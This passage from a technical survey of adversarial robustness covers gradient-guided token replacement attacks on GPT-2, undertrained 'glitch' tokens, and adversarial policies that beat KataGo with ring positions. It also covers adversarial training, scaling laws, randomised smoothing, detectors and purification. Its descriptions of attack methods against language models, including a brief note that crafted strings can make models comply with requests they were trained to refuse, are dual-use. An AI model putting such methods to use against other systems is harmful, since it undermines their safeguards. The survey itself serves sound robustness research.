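The attacker then tries the highest-ranked candidates and keeps the one that raises the error most. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this second step matters, using an attack that could replace up to 30% of the tokens in passages from Wikipedia. GPT-2's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next token, was 3.92 on the original text and 8.52 after random replacements. Using only the gradient's top candidate at each position raised the loss to 8.91, barely more than random replacement. However, the attack skipped replacements that didn't raise the loss, so it may have made fewer changes. Trying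 the top 100 candidates raised the loss to 11.65. The gradient is therefore useful for narrowing the search but unreliable for choosing a single replacement.

### Vocabulary entries that training barely reached

Engineers usually build a language model's vocabulary before training the model, often from text other than its training text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with small pieces of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A username that appears thousands of times on a forum can get its own entry. If the model's training text leaves out that forum, the entry remains in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurs in training. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as "TheNitrome" from the username "TheNitromeFan".

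These undertrained tokens are the most literal case of unvisited input and can make a model produce garbled or invented text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed an automatic way to find them. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token notorious for causing strange output.

Many models have separate embedding tables for reading and producing tokens. If a token never occurs in the input, the gradient never changes its input embedding, which keeps its small starting value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, like the unused weights of the linear classifier with 3,052 spare directions. Land and Bartolo therefore look for unusually short embeddings.

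Other models use one table for both purposes. Training then changes every entry at every step, because the model has to assign low probability to all the tokens that do not come next. Tokens that never occur all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the entries of known unused tokens to get a reference vector $u$, then compute for each entry $E_i$

$$1 - \frac{E_i\cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}.$$

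A value near zero suggests a token is undertrained. The most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary is then tested with prompts that would lead a model to repeat an ordinary token. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

One model, OLMo, has public training data, so Land and Bartolo could check their method against how often each token occurred in that data. Their measures closely matched those counts. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and testing only the top 2% found 175 of them.

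| Model | Vocabulary size | Confirmed undertrained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

The confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Comparing GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo is close to a controlled test of coverage, because the three models use essentially the same vocabulary. GPT-NeoX and Pythia learned from the same text that was used to build the vocabulary, and they have only 10 and 14 confirmed tokens. OLMo is about the same size as Pythia but learned from different text, and it has 178.

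Random text often contains undertrained tokens, whereas random noise rarely reaches the errors near photographs. If 1% of the vocabulary is undertrained, a text of 100 random tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one undertrained token, and even at 0.1% the chance is about 10%. Ordinary writing almost never contains them. Undertrained tokens show that training can leave parts of a model undetermined, but they explain only a small part of what can go wrong with text, since an attack can also use common words.

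### Typos and chosen replacements

Chan and colleagues also compared chosen tokens with several kinds of random change, including keyboard typos, which replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The table gives their results for GPT-2 when they changed 5% of the characters, words or tokens. The last column is the edit distance between GPT-2's output before and after the change, from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different).

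| Change to the input | Loss | Difference in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 0.13 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 0.21 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 0.18 |
| Tokens chosen by HotFlip | 5.38 | 0.25 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 0.51 |
| Random characters | 6.10 | 0.54 |

In all six models in the study, four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, chosen tokens did more harm than random ones in the same positions, whether 5% or 30% of the tokens were changed. But the gap was small compared with image attacks. On GPT-2, chosen tokens raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random ones at both rates, whereas for a flat decision boundary at CIFAR-10 size, a well-chosen direction is about 55 times as effective as a random one.

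The gap between worst-case and random changes to text is probably larger than measured here, because the attack picked positions at random and changed them one at a time. A stronger search would also choose which words to replace. The loss is an imperfect measure, because the model probably had to predict the inserted tokens, and implausible ones raise the loss even if the model handles the rest of the text normally. The comparison also does not show how often a classifier would mislabel the text.

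Random typos, a natural form of variation in text, harmed these small models more than the attack did, partly because they affected more words. When 5% of characters change, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one typo. A typo can also split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, so a change that a reader barely notices can greatly alter the model's input.

Larger models seem to cope better. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) describes a "seemingly surprising robustness" to scrambled characters and abnormal tokens. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) is less favourable. It summarises earlier studies in which even a typo such as "libarary" for "library" lowered the performance of small and large models, though larger ones had some protection. The coverage explanation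 can account for this tolerance, since web text contains many misspellings, but none of these results separates the effect of training data from that of model size.

*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports that models that write computer code tolerate character changes moderately well and word changes much less well. It attributes the difference to word changes altering the meaning of the code. Some of the failures on word changes may therefore come from a changed task rather than a weakness in the model. Crafted strings can also make a model comply with certain requests it was trained to refuse.

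### Opponents trained against KataGo

Go does not have this difficulty with meaning, because the rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The board has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so no program can train on more than a tiny share of them.

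KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

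Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo. Each opponent played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients.

The first opponent, trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, that opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second opponent, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits,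 where KataGo can take more than an hour per move.

The second opponent is not a strong Go player. *Human games*, a page from the same project, describes a novice on the team beating it convincingly. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and used it without computer help. The forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, started by RobertJasiek, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a strong program. Scientific American reports that KataGo's creator, David Wu, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

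### Groups that form a ring

The second opponent wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a loop, then surrounding and capturing that group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such positions are rare in human games but easy to create on purpose.

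Wu offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points at each layer. A simple method of counting a group's liberties would have each stone add its own to the count from one neighbour and pass the total to the next. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a group with six liberties might appear to have twelve. A correct method would have to track which points it had already counted.

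Both methods give the same answer in nearly all training games. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few to make the harder method worth learning. This closely matches the coverage explanation, in which two rules fit the data and the network learns the easier one.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea but didn't claim to know the exact algorithm. Removing the connection that closed the ring usually corrected KataGo's judgement, even when the rest of the position stayed much the same. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found a clear difference in a few parts of the network's 26th layer. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed its activity there in a similar way to breaking the ring.

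Other programs share the weakness. Using the same strategy and without further training, the opponent beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. These rates are low, but both programs are stronger than any human, and a novice can beat the opponent. In the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reports that both programs misjudged test positions with rings, as KataGo did.

### Retraining and new architectures

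In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that early progress was mainly in positions close to the capture, and that the network was still likely to misjudge earlier stages. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo, even at 32 visits. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

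Tseng and colleagues later attacked newer versions of KataGo, then tried to defend it over nine rounds, alternately training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. The table gives the results for the original attack and the attacks on defended programs.

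| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
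| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series, but new ones succeeded by changing the size or shape of the ring, or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. The network seems to have learned to counter particular rings without learning a rule that covers them all. The attack without rings exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

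The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program's training, but it won almost no games when KataGo searched more deeply. The last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when KataGo searched far more, but it used 26% as much computation as the defended program's training.

The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation, because the network misjudged rings even though it does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that would expose errors they all share. A shortage of ring examples could still be part of the cause, even if the convolutional design is not.

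A network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks did better on a narrower test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the network, which was trained on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded attack games, its "attack probability" was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. Those attacks targeted KataGo, so the test does not show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat that network. KataGo has since released transformer networks too. AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse games, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in *Transformers are here*, but these are gains in ordinary play.

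### Rare positions without small changes

In the attack on KataGo, the attacker steers a whole game by choosing its own legal moves instead of making a small change to an input. KataGo places the other half of the stones, and no position has to look almost the same as one it handles correctly. Wang and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Lan and colleagues that is closer to an image attack, in which adding two chosen moves to a position made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the attacker in that experiment can alter KataGo's own moves, which no real opponent can do.

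A targeted search can find rare failures in Go as it does in images. Wu estimates that dangerous ring positions occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, but an attacker that worked towards them beat the 2022 version of KataGo almost every time. The attacker learned which moves led to wins by playing many games, without using gradients through KataGo. Wu recalls testing several programs on ring positions by about 2020 or 2021, but knowing about the misjudgement did not provide a strategy for reliably producing it.

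The geometry of small distances in images does not carry over to Go, because a Go position has no tiny changes to add up. It has only 722 neighbours that differ at one point, even counting illegal ones, so a computer could check them all. The hard part is finding a sequence of moves that leads to a misjudged position when the opponent chooses its own replies. Text falls between images and Go, because embeddings give an attacker a gradient but every change to the text itself is discrete. The square-root rule does not describe a whole game, so the explanation for Go has to come from which positions self-play produces and which rule the network learns from them.

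## What defences reveal about the cause

If networks fail on crafted perturbations because training didn't cover nearby regions, then adding training points there should help. Many defences do this, so their successes and failures test the coverage explanation and show whether it matters which points are added.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made the first comparison between training on random noise and training on crafted perturbations, using MNIST digits. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of the digits they altered with the fast gradient sign method. They trained two more networks on noisy digits. For one, they randomly moved each pixel up or down by exactly 0.25, and the network still misread 86.2% of the crafted digits. For the other, they moved each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.25 in either direction, and the network misread 90.4%. Another network, trained on a mixture of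 ordinary digits and crafted ones that they regenerated as the network changed, misread 17.9%.

All the altered training digits stayed within the same L-infinity limit, so the large difference came from the direction of the changes. But the 17.9% figure makes the network look more robust than it is, because the attack took only one step. Multi-step attacks are much more successful against networks trained this way.

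### Why random noise helps so little

The linear classifier with 3,052 spare directions was fragile because natural images never adjust its leftover weights, $w_\perp$. Both noise and attacks move a training image into the spare directions, so both give training some grip on those weights. The grip differs enormously. Write $q(z) = 1/(1+e^z)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class when the correct class leads by an output of $z$. For an image with output 5, the average gradient on the leftover weights under noise of standard deviation $s$ is about

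$$s^2\,q(5)\,\bigl(1-q(5)\bigr)\,w_\perp,$$

and under the worst L2 change of size $\epsilon$ it is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|_2}\;q\bigl(5-\epsilon\|w\|_2\bigr)\,w_\perp.$$

Suppose the crafted perturbation and the noise both have an L2 size of 1.74, the most that the 8/255 limit allows on a CIFAR-10 image, and the leftover weights have length 5.52 as before. With a step size of 0.1, one training step on the crafted image shrinks the leftover weights by about 3%, while one step on noisy copies shrinks them, on average, by less than one part in a million. The crafted image has a large effect because the classifier is over 99% confident in the wrong label for it. The classifier already labels the noisy copies correctly with over 99% confidence, so training on them has almost no error to correct.

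Sutton and colleagues tried much stronger noise on their two-class CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows their test results, averaged over nine pairs of classes. "Attackable" is the share of correctly labelled images on which a search along one gradient direction succeeded.

| Largest random change per value | Typical L2 size of noise | Accuracy | Attackable | Average L2 size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
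| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

Mild noise made the networks easier to attack. The strongest noise raised the average attack size by a tenth but lowered accuracy by nine points. The increase in attack size may not reflect greater robustness. Sutton and colleagues point out that the less accurate networks probably mislabel the images nearest the boundary, and mislabelled images are left out of the average.

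Goodfellow and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on images of pure static, which lie much further from the data, until it no longer confidently classified any new static image as a digit. Changing a static image by a single gradient step was still enough to make the network confidently classify it as one.

These results weaken the simplest reading of the first two claims, that networks are vulnerable because input space is mostly empty. Filling some of that space with random points leaves the harmful directions almost as unconstrained as before. The results fit the fourth claim better, since the gradient search that attackers use also finds the points that training needs.

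### Training against the worst case

Modern adversarial training sets the weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The inner part of adversarial training finds the allowed change to an input that most increases the current network's error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual substitute for CIFAR-10, a gradient search that starts from a random change within the 8/255 limit and takes ten steps of 2/255 each. With this search, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

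Training with a shorter search for adversarial perturbations can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. At the smallest perturbation size tested, a one-step method gave 22.7% robust accuracy and a ten-step method gave 23.8%. At the largest, the one-step method gave 0% and the ten-step method gave 4.1%. The network trained with the one-step method had learned to withstand the perturbations that one step finds, but a longer search found others that fooled it. The repeatedly retrained versions of KataGo failed in much the same way against new attackers.

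Weak attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a defence from the same year that kept 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the weakest attack listed and 48% under the strongest. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore scores defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On the late-2020 leaderboard, the adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues' 2018 paper had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, while four newer defences, including one based on the data manifold, scored below 2%.

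Adversarial training works, so crafted points do supply a constraint that ordinary data lack, as the second claim predicts. But the rival account, in which networks rely on useful but fragile features, also predicts that adversarial training will work, because training on crafted images makes those features unreliable. The two accounts differ on how the training should affect accuracy on ordinary images. If a network's outputs in the unvisited regions were arbitrary, changing them should not reduce that accuracy, just as shrinking the leftover weights in the linear example leaves every natural output unchanged. If the fragile features carry real information, a network that can no longer use them should make more mistakes.

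Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. The ordinary network on RobustBench labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.14% for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about ten percentage points on ImageNet. But on MNIST's handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a large network's ordinary error rate from 1.14% to 0.78%. The loss on photographs favours the feature account but does not prove it, because a robust rule may simply need more examples to learn.

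### How much data a robust rule needs

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust rule can require many more examples than learning an accurate one. In a version of their model, each image has 3,072 values. Each value has an average of either +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite average in the other, with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 4. A classifier that knew the averages would almost never make a mistake, even if an attacker could change each value by 0.5.

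Now suppose the classifier's weights are the values of a single labelled image. It mislabels about 0.05% of new images, but an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 succeeds about 98% of the time. Each weight contains a small estimation error. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary image, but an attacker can choose changes that make their effects add up. If the weights are instead the average of eight labelled images, the attacker succeeds about 1% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, when the noise grows suitably with input dimension, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

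The data in this model vary in every direction, so fragility comes from estimating each weight too imprecisely, not from directions without data. The survey *It Is All About Data* reports the same general pattern across the literature, though the number of examples needed depends on the data distribution as well as the dimension. The theory therefore supports a link between too little data and fragility, but the cause is not always the empty regions described in the coverage explanation.

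Experiments on trained networks show the shortage of data directly. Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on nearly all of its 50,000 training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Extra training images help. RobustBench lists two networks of the same design, both from October 2020, one of which was trained on additional images. That network had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, against 57.14% for the other, and an ordinary accuracy of 91.10%, against 85.29%. Part of the ordinary accuracy lost in making a network robust is therefore due to a shortage of data.

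More data without adversarial training helps much less. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ten times as much data lowered attack success rates by only about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger lowered them by about 13.4%. Those attacks used noise, masks and corruptions, which are easier to withstand than changes optimised against the network.

### Model size and the limits of scale

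Bubeck and Sellke gave a reason in 2021 why size might matter. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$, and fits them more closely than the noise in their labels justifies. For data that spread out widely enough, they proved that its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network needs only about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples of dimension $d$, but about $nd$ to fit them smoothly. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million, or less if $d$ should be the data's intrinsic dimension. The law sets a minimum steepness but does not guarantee that a larger network will be smooth. It also does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise in its labels. Size alone is evidently not a defence, since large networks with ordinary training still fail on crafted perturbations.

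Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far size and data can take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted the loss with a formula whose simplest form is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The full formula also allows for the quality of the artificial images, which made a clear difference. With good images, the best use of extra computation was to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate.

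A network trained using the formula as a guide reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Its training data included 300 million different artificial images, with one real image mixed in for every seven artificial ones. Another network, trained only on artificial images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, which beat the earlier record for networks trained partly on real ones. Generators that learned from CIFAR-10 can't add information about cats or trucks that the dataset lacks. The success of training on their images therefore suggests that the 50,000 original photographs contain more information about robust classification than networks extract by training on them directly.

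The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments and assume that training methods stay the same.

Some of the missing 10% may be images that nobody could classify correctly. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set was 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like something else. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The attacks were not designed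 to fool people, so the human figures do not measure people's worst-case accuracy.

Progress has been steady but has taken a lot of compute. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 71% over six years. Later in 2024, *MeanSparse*, a method that makes already trained networks ignore small variations in their internal values, reported 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, though the ImageNet test allows changes of only 4/255. These are the highest figures from that year, and newer ones have been slow to appear on the RobustBench leaderboard. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, took 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, and none was newer than 2024.

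The scaling results give mixed support to the coverage explanation. Networks become more robust when they are trained on more natural-looking images, with a search around each one, which supports the idea that missing data contribute to fragility. Yet even after training on hundreds of millions of images, networks remain open to attack on about a quarter of test images. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the class regions of even the most robust networks have far higher dimension than natural images.

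### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing makes use of a network's tolerance of noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. Instead of classifying the image once, it classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label. The vote defines a new classifier:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\bigl(f(x+\eta)=c\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I),$$

where $f$ is the original network. If the winning label has probability $p$ above one half, no change with an L2 size below

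$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote.

The proof considers every possible shape for the region where $f$ gives the winning label. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all regions that contain a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most copies has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that worst case, the share left after the move is

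$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{s}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $R$. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far a network's nearest error is, assuming a flat boundary. Smoothing needs no such assumption because the guarantee belongs to the vote. The underlying network may still have an error very close to the image.

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the guaranteed radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$ if 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, and 0.32 if only 90% do. The noise has a length of about 14, so the network must recognise the object through noise about 24 times as long as the 0.58 radius. Ordinary networks usually can't, so smoothing normally starts with training on noise. Without smoothing, this training does little to protect the network, but it raises $p$, the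 share of noisy copies that get the same label.

Estimating $p$ takes many copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8 times the standard deviation. Sutton and colleagues object that defences based on random noise need an exponentially large number of samples in high dimensions to find one that changes the label. The objection is sound against using noise to test whether the original network has an error nearby, but weaker against smoothing, which replaces that network's answer with a vote and only has to estimate how the vote splits.

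The guarantee is much weaker for changes spread across all pixels. An L-infinity change of $\epsilon$ can have an L2 size of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the guaranteed change per value is only $R/\sqrt{d}$:

| Input dimension | Guaranteed change per value when $R = 0.58$ | L2 radius needed for 8/255 | Noise needed when $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2.7/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| 150,528 | 0.4/255 | 12.2 | 5.2 |

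The last column gives standard deviations on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. At ImageNet size, noise of 5.2 would completely obscure any photograph. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed 49% accuracy on ImageNet for L2 changes below 0.5, which is about a third of one brightness level per value when spread evenly. This difficulty at high resolution is similar to that of ordinary networks, which very small changes per value could fool on large pictures.

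Smoothing supports the fourth claim, because it works only if errors take up a small share of the noise cloud around an image. It counts against the third claim as stated, since smoothing usually helps only after a network has trained on heavy noise. It is little evidence of whether answers elsewhere are arbitrary, because a majority vote overrides a minority of wrong answers whatever caused them.

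### Detecting inputs that leave the natural data

If crafted perturbations push images off the data manifold, a detector that recognises natural images should be able to reject them. A radial basis function (RBF) network partly does this by design, because it responds strongly only near the patterns it has stored and has low confidence everywhere else. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one on MNIST, it misclassified 55.4% of the crafted digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A simple confidence threshold would have caught most of the errors. This supports the second claim, since confident wrong answers far from the data depend on how a network extrapolates.

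RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train. They also found that modelling the digits themselves, as well as their labels, was not enough to prevent the failure. A generative classifier that did this misread 97.5% of the crafted digits, although its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.88%.

Distance from the manifold is also a poor way to detect attacks. Camera noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.55, nearly all of it off the manifold, and many attacks on ordinary networks are no larger. A detector that relies on distance must therefore either accept such attacks or reject slightly grainy photographs. To avoid both errors, a detector has to recognise particular directions.

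Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors in 2017 and got past all of them with attacks designed for each. One detector used principal component analysis to look for unusual activity in directions where natural images hardly vary. It seemed to work on MNIST because attacks changed pixels at the edge of the image, where real digits almost never have ink. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, the difference between natural and attacked images disappeared.

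Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that reliable detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts the original image, and either labels it correctly or rejects it after any change up to size $\epsilon$. It can then be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches all points within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. The search always succeeds because the original image is among those points. The label is correct because every point searched is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the detector rejects any that would be mislabelled. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof shows that if a strong detector exists, so does a strong classifier. This is a reason to doubt detectors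 that seem to succeed where robust classifiers fail.

Broken detectors show that existing detectors cannot reliably recognise when an attack has left the manifold. These failures are still consistent with the idea that ordinary attacks leave it, because a detector is usually a learned classifier itself, with its own errors for an attacker to find.

### Moving inputs back towards natural data

Purification tries to repair an altered image instead of rejecting it. In the linear example, a perfect purifier would remove the attack's component of length 0.88 in the spare directions and leave the component of length 0.16 within the natural subspace. The attacker would then have to move the image by 5 within the subspace, instead of 0.89 in total. On real images, Shamir and colleagues found that attacks confined to an approximate CIFAR-10 manifold had to be about six times as long as unrestricted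 ones, so good purification should make attacks harder but not impossible.

An early method, PixelDefend, used a generative model to nudge pixels towards more probable values. The defence looked strong because attackers could not get a useful gradient through it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the defence as usual but computed the gradient as if it returned its input unchanged. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

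Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step, improved on this. In 2022, Nie and colleagues published DiffPure, which adds noise to the input to mask much of the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to clean up the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. They reported a robust accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10. In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked the whole process by following the gradient through the cleaning steps and averaging it over many random draws of noise. Accuracy fell to about 47% for one standard classifier.

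That is still far above the zero of an unprotected network and close to the result of Madry and colleagues, even though neither the classifier nor the diffusion model was trained on crafted images. This is some of the better evidence that ordinary attacks rely on changes that natural images do not contain. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because the attacker may have moved images along the manifold or may have found errors in the diffusion model, which is also a deep network that takes raw pixels as input.

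More recent work suggests that purification may not need a model of natural images. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) rebuilds each picture from a compact mathematical description, starting with coarse structure and adding detail. Under AutoAttack, it beat the next best method by 1.67 points on CIFAR-100, 1.84 on ImageNet, and an average of 0.36 on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's drop in measured robustness is a reason to treat these gains as provisional until they hold up against attacks designed for the method. If they do, some of purification's success may come from discarding fine detail that attackers exploit, rather than from returning images to the data manifold.
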